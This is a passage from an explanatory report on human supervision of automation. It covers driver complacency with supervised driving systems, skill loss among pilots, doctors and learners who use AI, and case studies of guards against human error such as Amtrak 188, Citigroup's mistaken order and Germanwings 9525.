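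Uber had also weakened the supervision by reducing each car's crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the video from the camera facing the operator. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

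### Supervised driving up to 2026

Cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision have become common since these crashes, and drivers still stop watching. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that had found 211 frontal crashes that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. Foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers, but further crashes led NHTSA to open another inquiry into whether the changes were adequate.

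These counts don't show whether supervised cars are more dangerous than ordinary ones, because they leave out the crashes that automation prevented. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found little evidence that supervised automation prevents crashes. It also rated 14 supervised systems on their safeguards, and judged 11 poor and only one acceptable.

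Research on drivers' attention is less one-sided than the crash reports. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who did other things while the car drove knew less about the traffic around them than people driving by hand. But *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found that drivers look away from the road much more often, while others did not.

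Courts and regulators have begun to hold manufacturers partly responsible for inattentive drivers. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third to blame for a fatal 2019 crash, in which the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas with the newer Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, after reports that cars had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes. In countries that apply it, a United Nations regulation in force since September 2024 requires supervised systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged. Since July 2026, all new cars in the European Union have needed a system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not the car can steer itself.

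### What keeps people checking

Regulators have chosen attention monitoring as the remedy, and how well it works depends on what the sensor measures. A sensor in the steering wheel measures the pressure of a hand, which is weak evidence of where the driver is looking, while a camera can follow the eyes. The European rules require a warning once a driver travelling at 50 km/h or more has looked away for 3.5 seconds. At 100 km/h the car covers 97 metres in that time, the full distance a driver needs to react and stop, so the warning may come too late for a hazard that has just appeared. It should still prevent minutes of inattention like those before the Florida crash. A camera cannot detect when someone looks at a reading without taking it in, as some people did in Manzey's experiments.

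Seeded failures address the cause more directly by giving people's checks something to find. Airport scanners, for example, can insert a false image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag and tell the operator afterwards that it was a test. Manzey and colleagues found that experiencing a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did, and in the earlier studies, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them. Seeding also lets an organisation estimate how many mistakes its staff catch, which it could not do from a handful of real failures. If staff catch 80 of 100 planted mistakes, their estimated catch rate is 80%, though this will be too high if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones. Nobody can safely plant a failure in a car on a public road, so drivers would need to experience them in a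 simulator.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, neither confidence scores nor explanations helped much on average. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. For example, if a program highlights the sentence in a contract that its answer depends on, a lawyer can check the answer in seconds, while a paragraph of fluent reasoning takes longer to check and may sound convincing without being right.

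*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they must make their own decision before seeing it. This is the best-supported change to the way advice is presented, and it suits separate decisions such as reading a scan or approving a loan. However, it loses much of the time the computer would save, and it can't work for continuous tasks such as driving. An organisation could reduce the lost time by asking for an independent judgment only in a random sample of cases and in those where a mistake would do the most harm.

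The evidence for threatening people with blame is weaker. In the study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Alberdi et al. (2009) add that apparent overreliance has several causes, so training or new procedures may fix one and miss the rest.

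Tests of these remedies should also measure how often people accept correct output, since a supervisor who rejects everything will catch every mistake.

Where the computer is good enough alone, the designer can remove the supervisor. Waymo runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel, and its researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles, these cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. A bored person in the driving seat would add little safety and might sometimes override a correct action. Removing the driver also forces the company to build a car that can handle its own failures, for example by stopping safely when a sensor breaks. A company that can't yet build such a car still needs supervisors, and should measure how many failures they catch before relying on them on public roads.

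## When people lose the skills they may need

A supervisor who notices a failure in time must still be able to do the computer's job. Pilots who have watched an autopilot for ten years may see at once that it has switched off, but still fly badly because they are out of practice. Researchers call this deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a computer has taken it over.

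### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known account of how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators of industrial plants. She started from the leftover problem, in which designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, including taking over when the automatic control fails. Designers can automate mostly the easy work, but operators learned to handle the plant and stayed good at it by doing that work. Automation therefore leaves them the hardest part of the job without the practice that prepared them for it.

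An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a tank by ten degrees smoothly, with one or two adjustments. A beginner turns the heat up too far, then down too far, so the temperature swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an operator who has spent years only watching may control the tank like a beginner. In an emergency, this operator also can't tell whether the temperature is swinging because the plant is faulty or because the last adjustment was too large.

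Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom training is a poor substitute for practice, since people learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing the result. Written procedures help with the failures someone foresaw, but the operator has to work out what to do about the rest. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the control room to provide intelligence.

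She also saw that the harm could take years to appear. Former manual operators were watching over the automated plants of her day, and could still draw on what they had learned by hand. Their successors would never have that experience. A company could therefore automate a plant and discover the problem only after its older staff had retired.

### Three reasons for doing worse without help

People who do badly without a computer may have lost a skill, never learned it, or only need time to adjust to the computer's sudden absence. A taxi driver who once knew a city by heart but can't find the way after ten years of satellite navigation has lost a skill. A new driver who has always used satellite navigation never learned to find the way without it. A driver whose device broke this morning may miss a few turnings while waiting for its instructions, then drive normally by the afternoon.

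A single test without the computer can't distinguish these cases, and they need different remedies:

| Cause | Comparison that reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The same people before automation and long after, with no quick recovery | Refresher practice |
| Skill never learned | People who learned with the computer and people who learned without it | Teaching and unaided practice |
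| Help just withdrawn | The same people straight after losing the help and some weeks later | Warning and time to readjust |

### Which flying skills fade

Skills also fade at different rates. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

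In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly constantly but let computers do most of the flying. They put 16 airline pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. All 16 had learned to fly by hand and navigate by radio beacons early in their careers. Only two still sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots how to steer) turned off, and none practised navigating by beacon alone.

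| Task without the usual automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Stay within 10 knots of the assigned speed during arrival | 7 of 48 attempts |
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Hold altitude when one altimeter is wrong | 12 of 16 pilots |
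| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings are wrong | 15 of 16 pilots |

The pilots still flew well by hand. During arrival, there were four speed errors in 48 attempts with the autopilot on and seven without it, which was not a significant difference. They also remembered how to use the beacons. They made mistakes when they had to work out where they were and what came next, and only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without an error.

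The pilots also struggled with faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the system that normally reports such faults. All of them noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude.

Pilots whose minds wandered more often during the flights made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following what the computer does lose the ability to do it themselves. That would make skill loss a delayed effect of complacency. But the correlation could also arise because people who struggle to concentrate navigate worse, even if they have lost no skill.

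The study also lacked results from before these pilots began using automation, so some may never have been good at diagnosing faulty instruments. The copilot worked for the researchers and kept quiet about mistakes that a real copilot should point out, so airline crews would probably make fewer errors than these pilots did.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand, and concluded that automation does erode fine-motor flying skills. This may be compatible with Casner and colleagues' finding, because they counted only large errors, such as straying more than 10 knots or 300 feet. A pilot could become noticeably less smooth without making errors that large.

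### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable for about a minute, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall.

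The crew could have kept the aircraft flying by holding a suitable nose angle and engine thrust. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain had been resting and returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling fast. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

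BEA lists among the contributing factors that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. Crews did not fly by hand at that height in normal service either. The copilots had practised stalls only at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning. At cruising altitude, the margin between a normal angle of attack and a stall is much smaller.

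This fits Bainbridge's argument, since the autopilot did the easy flying and the copilots took over only when something had failed. But it is mainly a case of pilots never having learned a skill. The BEA did not find that they had once been able to handle such a failure and had lost that ability through using automation.

More practice would not have removed the other causes of the accident. No message in the cockpit identified the conflicting speed readings. The flight director kept disappearing and returning, and may have led the copilot to hold the nose up. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots and sounded again when he lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to bring the warning back. BEA also cited the shock of the event and poor coordination between the pilots. It noted that other crews with unreliable airspeed readings had tended to treat stall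 warnings as false.

Casner and colleagues' pilots did better in a similar situation. False airspeed readings led 15 of the 16 to a stall warning, and 14 pilots responded by lowering the nose. But half of the 16 had at least four warnings before they dealt with the problem.

### Doctors working without their AI

Autopilots have been in use for so long that few pilots without experience of them are left for comparison. Colonoscopy offers a more recent change to study. A doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and since about 2020 AI systems have been able to mark suspicious spots on the screen.

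*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. In examinations performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4 per cent) during the three months before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) during the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

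But nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or detection may vary with the season. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a fall, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI in other examinations and may have been waiting for its marks out of habit.

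A Norwegian trial tested doctors after taking the AI away altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and recorded how often they found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
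| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas, 0.69, is below that range, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

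Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. An eye-tracking study they cite found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the AI is on, a habit they might carry into unaided examinations and later drop. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied much on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

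A third study is harder to reconcile with the Polish result. Okumura and colleagues tracked unaided examinations for three years after AI came into use and found no decline, although the doctors' growing experience could have hidden one. The Polish finding is therefore a warning that later studies have not confirmed. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then test all of them without it, immediately and again several weeks later.

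### Learners who let the AI do the work

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned learners to practise with or without AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second group also had a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version of the chatbot that used teachers' advice to give hints without giving the answers. All the students then took a test without AI.

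| Group | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more than without AI | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% more than without AI | About the same |

These scores, from KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, show that work done with help can be a misleading measure of learning. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought that both AI groups were learning faster than the rest. Students with the ordinary chatbot probably copied answers and skipped the thinking that would have taught them the method. The sudden loss of help does not explain their poor test results, because the tutor group lost its help too and did as well as students who had never had any.

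In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect in adults at work. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python programming library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. The Decoder reports that the AI group scored about 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards and the others about 65 per cent, and that the AI saved only about two minutes out of 25, a time saving that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, according to Engineer's Codex.

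How people used the assistant seemed to matter. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked it about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it can't show what happens to someone who works with a library for a year.

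*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked on logic puzzles first without AI, then with the option to ask it for help, and then without it again. People asked more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse in the final test. As with the engineers, part of this difference may reflect who chose to ask, but the results suggest that designers can influence how much people practise by making answers easier or harder to get.

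### Deciding which skills to keep

Nobody can keep practising everything that computers now do, so an organisation has to choose. A skill is worth preserving if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Will someone have to take over the task if the computer fails?
2. Will someone have to judge the computer's output, and does judging it require the skill?
3. Will someone have to teach successors to do either of these?

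If all three answers are no, the organisation can let the skill go. Elevator attendants once had to stop the car level with each floor by hand. If the controls fail now, the car stops and a technician frees the passengers, so nobody in the building needs the attendant's skill.

Which parts of a skill people need to keep depends on what backup they have if the computer fails. Airline pilots could stop learning to tune radio beacons if a second computer or an air traffic controller could guide them instead. But they would still need to know where the aircraft was and whether the guidance made sense. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied had kept the ability to tune a beacon but had become worse at keeping track of the flight, which they would need to do even with such a backup.

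People can sometimes judge a result they couldn't produce themselves, but reviewing a program usually requires the ability to write it, because someone who doesn't understand the code can miss its faults. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned least about finding faults, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. People who oversee AI agents face the same difficulty.

The time available to respond to a failure determines how many people need the skill. One specialist on call may be enough if someone must act within an hour, but everyone on duty has to be ready if the limit is 30 seconds.

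A rough calculation then shows how much practice is worth paying for:

yearly value of practice = takeovers per year × reduction in the chance of failure × harm of a failure

Suppose operators have to take over a plant once in ten years, practice cuts their chance of failing from 30 to 10 per cent, and a failure costs 50 million. Practice is then worth 1 million a year. If the automation improves and they take over only once in 100 years, practice is worth only 100,000 a year. A training programme costing 300,000 a year would be worth the money before the improvement but not after it.

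Bainbridge remarked that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She was right that operators who rarely take over get no practice from their ordinary work, so each takeover needs more preparation. But the training is also used less often, so it may be cheaper to remove the need for the skill unless a failure would be catastrophic. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive. Pilots still need to be able to fly their aircraft because it can't stop in the air.

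### Ways to keep a skill

Organisations have four main ways to keep skills alive:

| Method | Best suited to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manual practice during normal work | Ordinary tasks that are safe to do by hand | Worse results while the computer is off |
| Simulators | Rare or dangerous failures | Equipment, instructors and staff time |
| Rotation through unaided work | Skills that need long, varied experience | Extra staff and weeks of worse results |
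| AI that teaches | Learning new skills | Slower work than with AI that gives answers |

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. This needs no new equipment, but customers or patients may get worse results during that time. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 7.6 more patients per 100 while using the AI than before they had it.

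Manual practice also has to cover the skills that fade. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but most kept the flight director on, so they practised moving the controls and little else. Casner and colleagues recommend some flying without the flight director and more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis. They also suggest that pilots follow the computer's work more actively, but doubt whether people can keep that up when the system seldom fails.

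Simulators let people practise handling failures that would be too dangerous to cause on purpose. Bainbridge wrote that a crude simulator can teach how a plant behaves, but that training fast reactions requires an accurate and therefore expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general ways of solving problems.

This training is often too predictable. BEA found that trainees more or less knew which failures to expect, so they never experienced the shock of a real one. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots whose regular training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings handled the faulty instruments no better than the others, perhaps because airlines repeat a few familiar failures. Instructors should therefore vary the faults and not announce them.

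Under rotation, staff take turns working without the computer for weeks at a time. There is little direct evidence for it. In the colonoscopy studies, the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did some examinations without AI. If AI caused that fall, doing some cases unaided was not enough to protect their skills. The Norwegians, who had a long period without AI, showed no lasting loss. Longer periods of unaided work may therefore be better than alternating cases, though this is a guess from two studies that measured different things.

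AI that teaches has the best experimental support, but the experiments tested learning a skill rather than keeping one. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people working on mathematics problems, those who got hints from ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent and those without help by 1.85 per cent. Results with hints written by human tutors were not significantly different from those with ChatGPT's. The Turkish students with the hint-giving tutor learned no more than their classmates, but those classmates had textbooks and notes. A teaching AI can therefore help people who would otherwise be stuck, and it at least avoids the harm that the ordinary chatbot did. But it works only if learners use it, and a student in a hurry can open another chatbot that just gives the answer.

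Whichever method an organisation chooses, it needs to test people without the computer, because records of ordinary work don't show how skilled they are. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the data that companies collect on AI use show the use of existing skills far more readily than the formation of new ones. Two programmers may submit equally good code with AI even though only one of them could have written it alone.

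*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a programming contest site, suggests that unaided tests can tell such people apart. Ordinary users who practiced in a way the study links to AI improved more slowly, but this was not true of users on the rosters of elite contests, which ban AI. Because the study only observed people's habits, it can't prove that AI slowed anyone down. An airline or hospital could learn more by testing its own staff unaided before it introduces a system and every year afterwards. It could retest anyone who did poorly a few weeks later to find out whether they had lost the skill or only needed time to readjust.

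## When people act without enough limits

Practice makes mistakes rarer but does not prevent them all, and some do serious harm before anyone can correct them. Without enough controls on what people can do, a slip of the hand may take effect immediately, or someone may exceed a known limit or turn off a safety system that is working correctly. A person who means harm can also act alone.

Such disasters, which people often blame on human error, should count as design failures when the people responsible for the system could have known about the danger and had an affordable way to prevent the harmful action or catch it in time. Shneiderman goes further and argues that deadly human mistakes should count as design failures. That is too sweeping, since no designer can foresee every mistake.

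### Amtrak train 188

On 12 May 2015, an Amtrak train from Washington to New York entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph (171 km/h), more than twice the limit of 50 mph. It derailed, killing eight of the 253 people on board and sending 185 to hospital.

The train's engineer was experienced, rested and sober, and had taken the curve hundreds of times, according to NTSB's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 188* (2016). He had been listening to a six-minute radio conversation about a nearby train whose windscreen had shattered. In the dark, he probably mistook the right-hand bend he had just left for a similar one beyond the curve, after which trains may run at 110 mph, and so he accelerated. He braked as he entered the curve, but three seconds later the train was still travelling at 102 mph, above the 98 mph at which it was likely to derail.

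Amtrak had already installed a signal to slow trains automatically before this curve, but only for trains going the other way. After a 1990 accident in Boston, it had looked for curves where a train might derail if the engineer forgot to slow down. Westbound trains approached this one at up to 110 mph, so Amtrak added the signal for them. Eastbound trains had a limit of 80 mph before the curve. Amtrak assumed that an engineer who forgot the curve would still obey that limit and so stay below 98 mph. But an engineer who had lost track of where he was could break both limits with a single mistake.

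After the crash, Amtrak protected the eastbound track too. In December 2015 it introduced positive train control there, which follows trains by radio and brakes them before they exceed a speed limit. The older system reacted only after a train had gone too fast and did not cover every limit.

Progressive Railroading reports that some members of the safety board objected to naming the lack of train control as the probable cause, because the engineer is primarily responsible for a train whether or not it has such a system. The final report named the engineer's loss of awareness as the probable cause and the missing system as a contributing factor. ISHN, a safety magazine, quoted the board's chairman as saying that such technology exists because everyone is fallible, however skilled. His point matters more for preventing the next crash than the order of the causes, because Amtrak could install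 a signal but could not hire engineers who never lose their place.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one box for the order's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

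The order then passed through several guards, which the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's financial conduct regulator, describes:

| Guard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Value shown on the order screen | A price feed had failed, so the screen showed minus 58 million, which looked right |
| Warning box | It listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 at a time, and the trader overrode all that allowed it |
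| Hard limits on single shares | They stopped $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | It showed about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks in the trading program | They rejected or suspended orders worth $170 billion |
| Staff monitoring orders | They did not pass on 284 alerts about large orders |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after sending it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

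A trader can override a soft limit but not a hard one. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the 711 warnings concerned hard limits. The other 646 were soft, and the trader dismissed them all with a single click. The most useful warning would have shown that the whole order exceeded $100 million, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount because the price feed had failed.

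The main gap was the lack of a hard limit on the whole order. Each stock had a hard limit of $2 billion, but the order contained 349 stocks, so up to $698 billion could have passed. Citigroup later cut the limit per stock to $250 million. That would still allow $87 billion, so it also added a $4 billion limit on the whole order, which its New York desk had used since 2013.

A limit of $4 billion is 69 times the order the trader intended, so it would rarely block ordinary work. But it would not stop someone who typed one zero too many and sold $580 million of shares. Catching smaller mistakes like that requires a soft limit with a warning that people actually read.

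### Three Mile Island

Unlike the Citigroup trader, who mistyped an order, the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did what they intended, but they misunderstood the state of the reactor. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Within a few minutes the operators had shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The reactor lost about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. At full flow the pumps could have replaced about three times that much, but the operators had cut the flow, and about half of the core melted.

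The operators had reasons for what they did. A gauge showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, and they had learned in training never to let that vessel fill completely. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the vessel. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and they took this to mean the valve had closed.

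The danger was foreseeable, because operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open, in September 1977. They found the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so the core was undamaged. But nobody made sure that operators at similar plants learned from the incident.

A sensor on the valve itself would have corrected the operators' understanding of the plant. A rule about when they could reduce the cooling would have been a second safeguard. After the accident, American regulators told operators of such plants to keep the pumps running until the water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. Under this rule, operators can still stop the pumps when cooling is no longer needed, but they must first check a measurement that would have revealed the mistake made by the operators in the accident.

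### Germanwings flight 9525

Sensors and warnings help people who want to avoid a crash, but the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 caused one deliberately. On 24 March 2015, he waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. An automatic voice told him to pull up throughout the last 25 seconds of the flight, but it made no difference. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps about ten minutes after he set the descent, killing all 150 people on board.

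The captain could not get back into the cockpit. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) explains that the crew outside could enter an emergency code if both pilots had collapsed. A buzzer would sound in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and the door would then unlock for five seconds. But a pilot inside could move a switch to "LOCK", which disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could do so again whenever the time ran out.

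That switch was meant to guard against hijackers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required reinforced cockpit doors, and the switch could keep a hijacker out even if he learned the code. The rules took little account of a dangerous pilot inside. In November 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner had already locked out his co-pilot and crashed the aircraft, killing 33 people.

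Another safeguard should have kept the co-pilot from flying. European rules required pilots to report a decline in their own health, but he had reasons to stay silent. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance against a long-term loss of income. His illness may also have impaired his judgment. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the flight, but neither that doctor nor the co-pilot's psychiatrist told the authorities. BEA therefore recommended clearer rules on medical confidentiality, support programmes for pilots and protection against the cost of losing a licence.

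BEA did not recommend a new door, because it judged attacks from outside to be the greater threat. The European regulator had already advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, so that a flight attendant could open the door. BEA saw some benefit in this but noted that pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them, and that the rule lets in another person who might be dangerous. The regulator later let airlines decide, and Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, dropped the rule in 2017.

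### Choosing a guard

The FAA's 2003 standard asks designers to make systems both error resistant, so that mistakes are hard to make, and error tolerant, so that the mistakes people still make do less harm. The usual guards differ mainly in who can get past them:

| Guard | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the person about a danger | The person may not read or believe it |
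| Confirmation | Asks the person to approve the action again | People approve out of habit, or because they still hold the same false belief |
| Soft limit | Stops the action until the person overrides it | The person who made the mistake can lift the limit |
| Hard limit | Blocks every action beyond a set value | Smaller mistakes pass, and rare legitimate actions do not |
| Interlock | Blocks an action until stated conditions are met | The sensors may misjudge the conditions |
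| Two-person rule | Requires two people to agree | Both may make the same mistake, or one may approve without checking |

A confirmation prompt is useful against slips, because someone who has typed in the wrong box may notice on a second look. It works better if the person has to enter something new. Citigroup's trader only had to click "OK", but would have had to think about the amount if the screen had required the total value in words. Even a good prompt would probably not have helped the Amtrak engineer, who would have approved a speed of 106 mph because he thought he was past the curve. Protecting against a mistaken belief about the situation requires a safeguard that gets its information from another source, as train control does.

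A safeguard protects against someone who intends harm only if that person cannot remove it. Suppose one bank employee in 1,000 would misuse the power to make a large payment. If the bank pairs employees at random, only about one pair in a million would consist of two such people. This protects the bank only if neither employee can pay without the other. A second person in a cockpit provides much weaker protection, because either pilot can crash the aircraft alone and the other person can only watch and perhaps intervene.

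Two people can also make the same mistake. A rail union argued that a second engineer in the cab would have prevented the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB replied that there was too little data to show that second engineers prevent accidents, and it listed many accidents in which two qualified people had both failed to act.

### Why people dismiss warnings

Hospitals can measure how often people dismiss warnings, because prescribing software records each alert and the response to it. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them. Karen Nanji and colleagues later found that prescribers overrode 53 per cent of 157,483 alerts about outpatient prescriptions.

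A high override rate does not prove carelessness. Nanji's group had reviewers check a sample of the overrides, and they judged about 53 per cent appropriate. This implies that prescribers wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts (0.53 overridden × 0.47 inappropriate). The reviewers judged 92 per cent of allergy alert overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of overrides of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital could therefore stop showing allergy alerts for drugs that the patient has already taken safely, and make the kidney alerts harder to dismiss.

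Pointless warnings also take attention away from important ones. Suppose a program gives 100 warnings a month, ten of them vital, and doctors heed 80 per cent of each kind. They act on eight of the vital ones. If the hospital adds 400 minor warnings and doctors now heed only 30 per cent, they act on three of the vital ones. Reading warnings takes time too. Citigroup's trader would have needed more than 35 minutes to read all 711 warnings at three seconds each, while the market was moving.

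### When a guard blocks the right action

Replacing a warning with a block can prevent mistakes, but it can also stop people from doing something necessary. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested software that almost completely blocked doctors from ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make its effect dangerously strong. Doctors gave up the combination in 57 per cent of cases with the block and 14 per cent without it. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

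An emergency bypass lets people get past a guard when it blocks something necessary. It is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a hospital's software blocks 1,000 prescriptions a year, of which 950 are dangerous and 50 are needed. With an override button, doctors release 45 of the needed prescriptions and 95 of the dangerous ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the button does more harm than good. If doctors must instead phone a pharmacist, they might release 40 of the needed prescriptions and only 10 of the dangerous ones, which would make the bypass worth having even though it is less convenient.

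Like other overrides, a bypass helps only if people have time to use it and know something that the guard's sensors do not detect. Bypassing the guard should take more effort than ordinary use, and the person the guard is meant to stop should not control the bypass. Elevators, for example, have an override for firefighters that ordinary passengers cannot use.

Reverse thrust slows an airliner after landing by directing the engines' thrust forwards, but using it in flight can be catastrophic. In 1991 a reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 deployed by itself during the climb, and all 223 people on board died. Shneiderman cites as a good example of a limit on pilots the interlock that blocks reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

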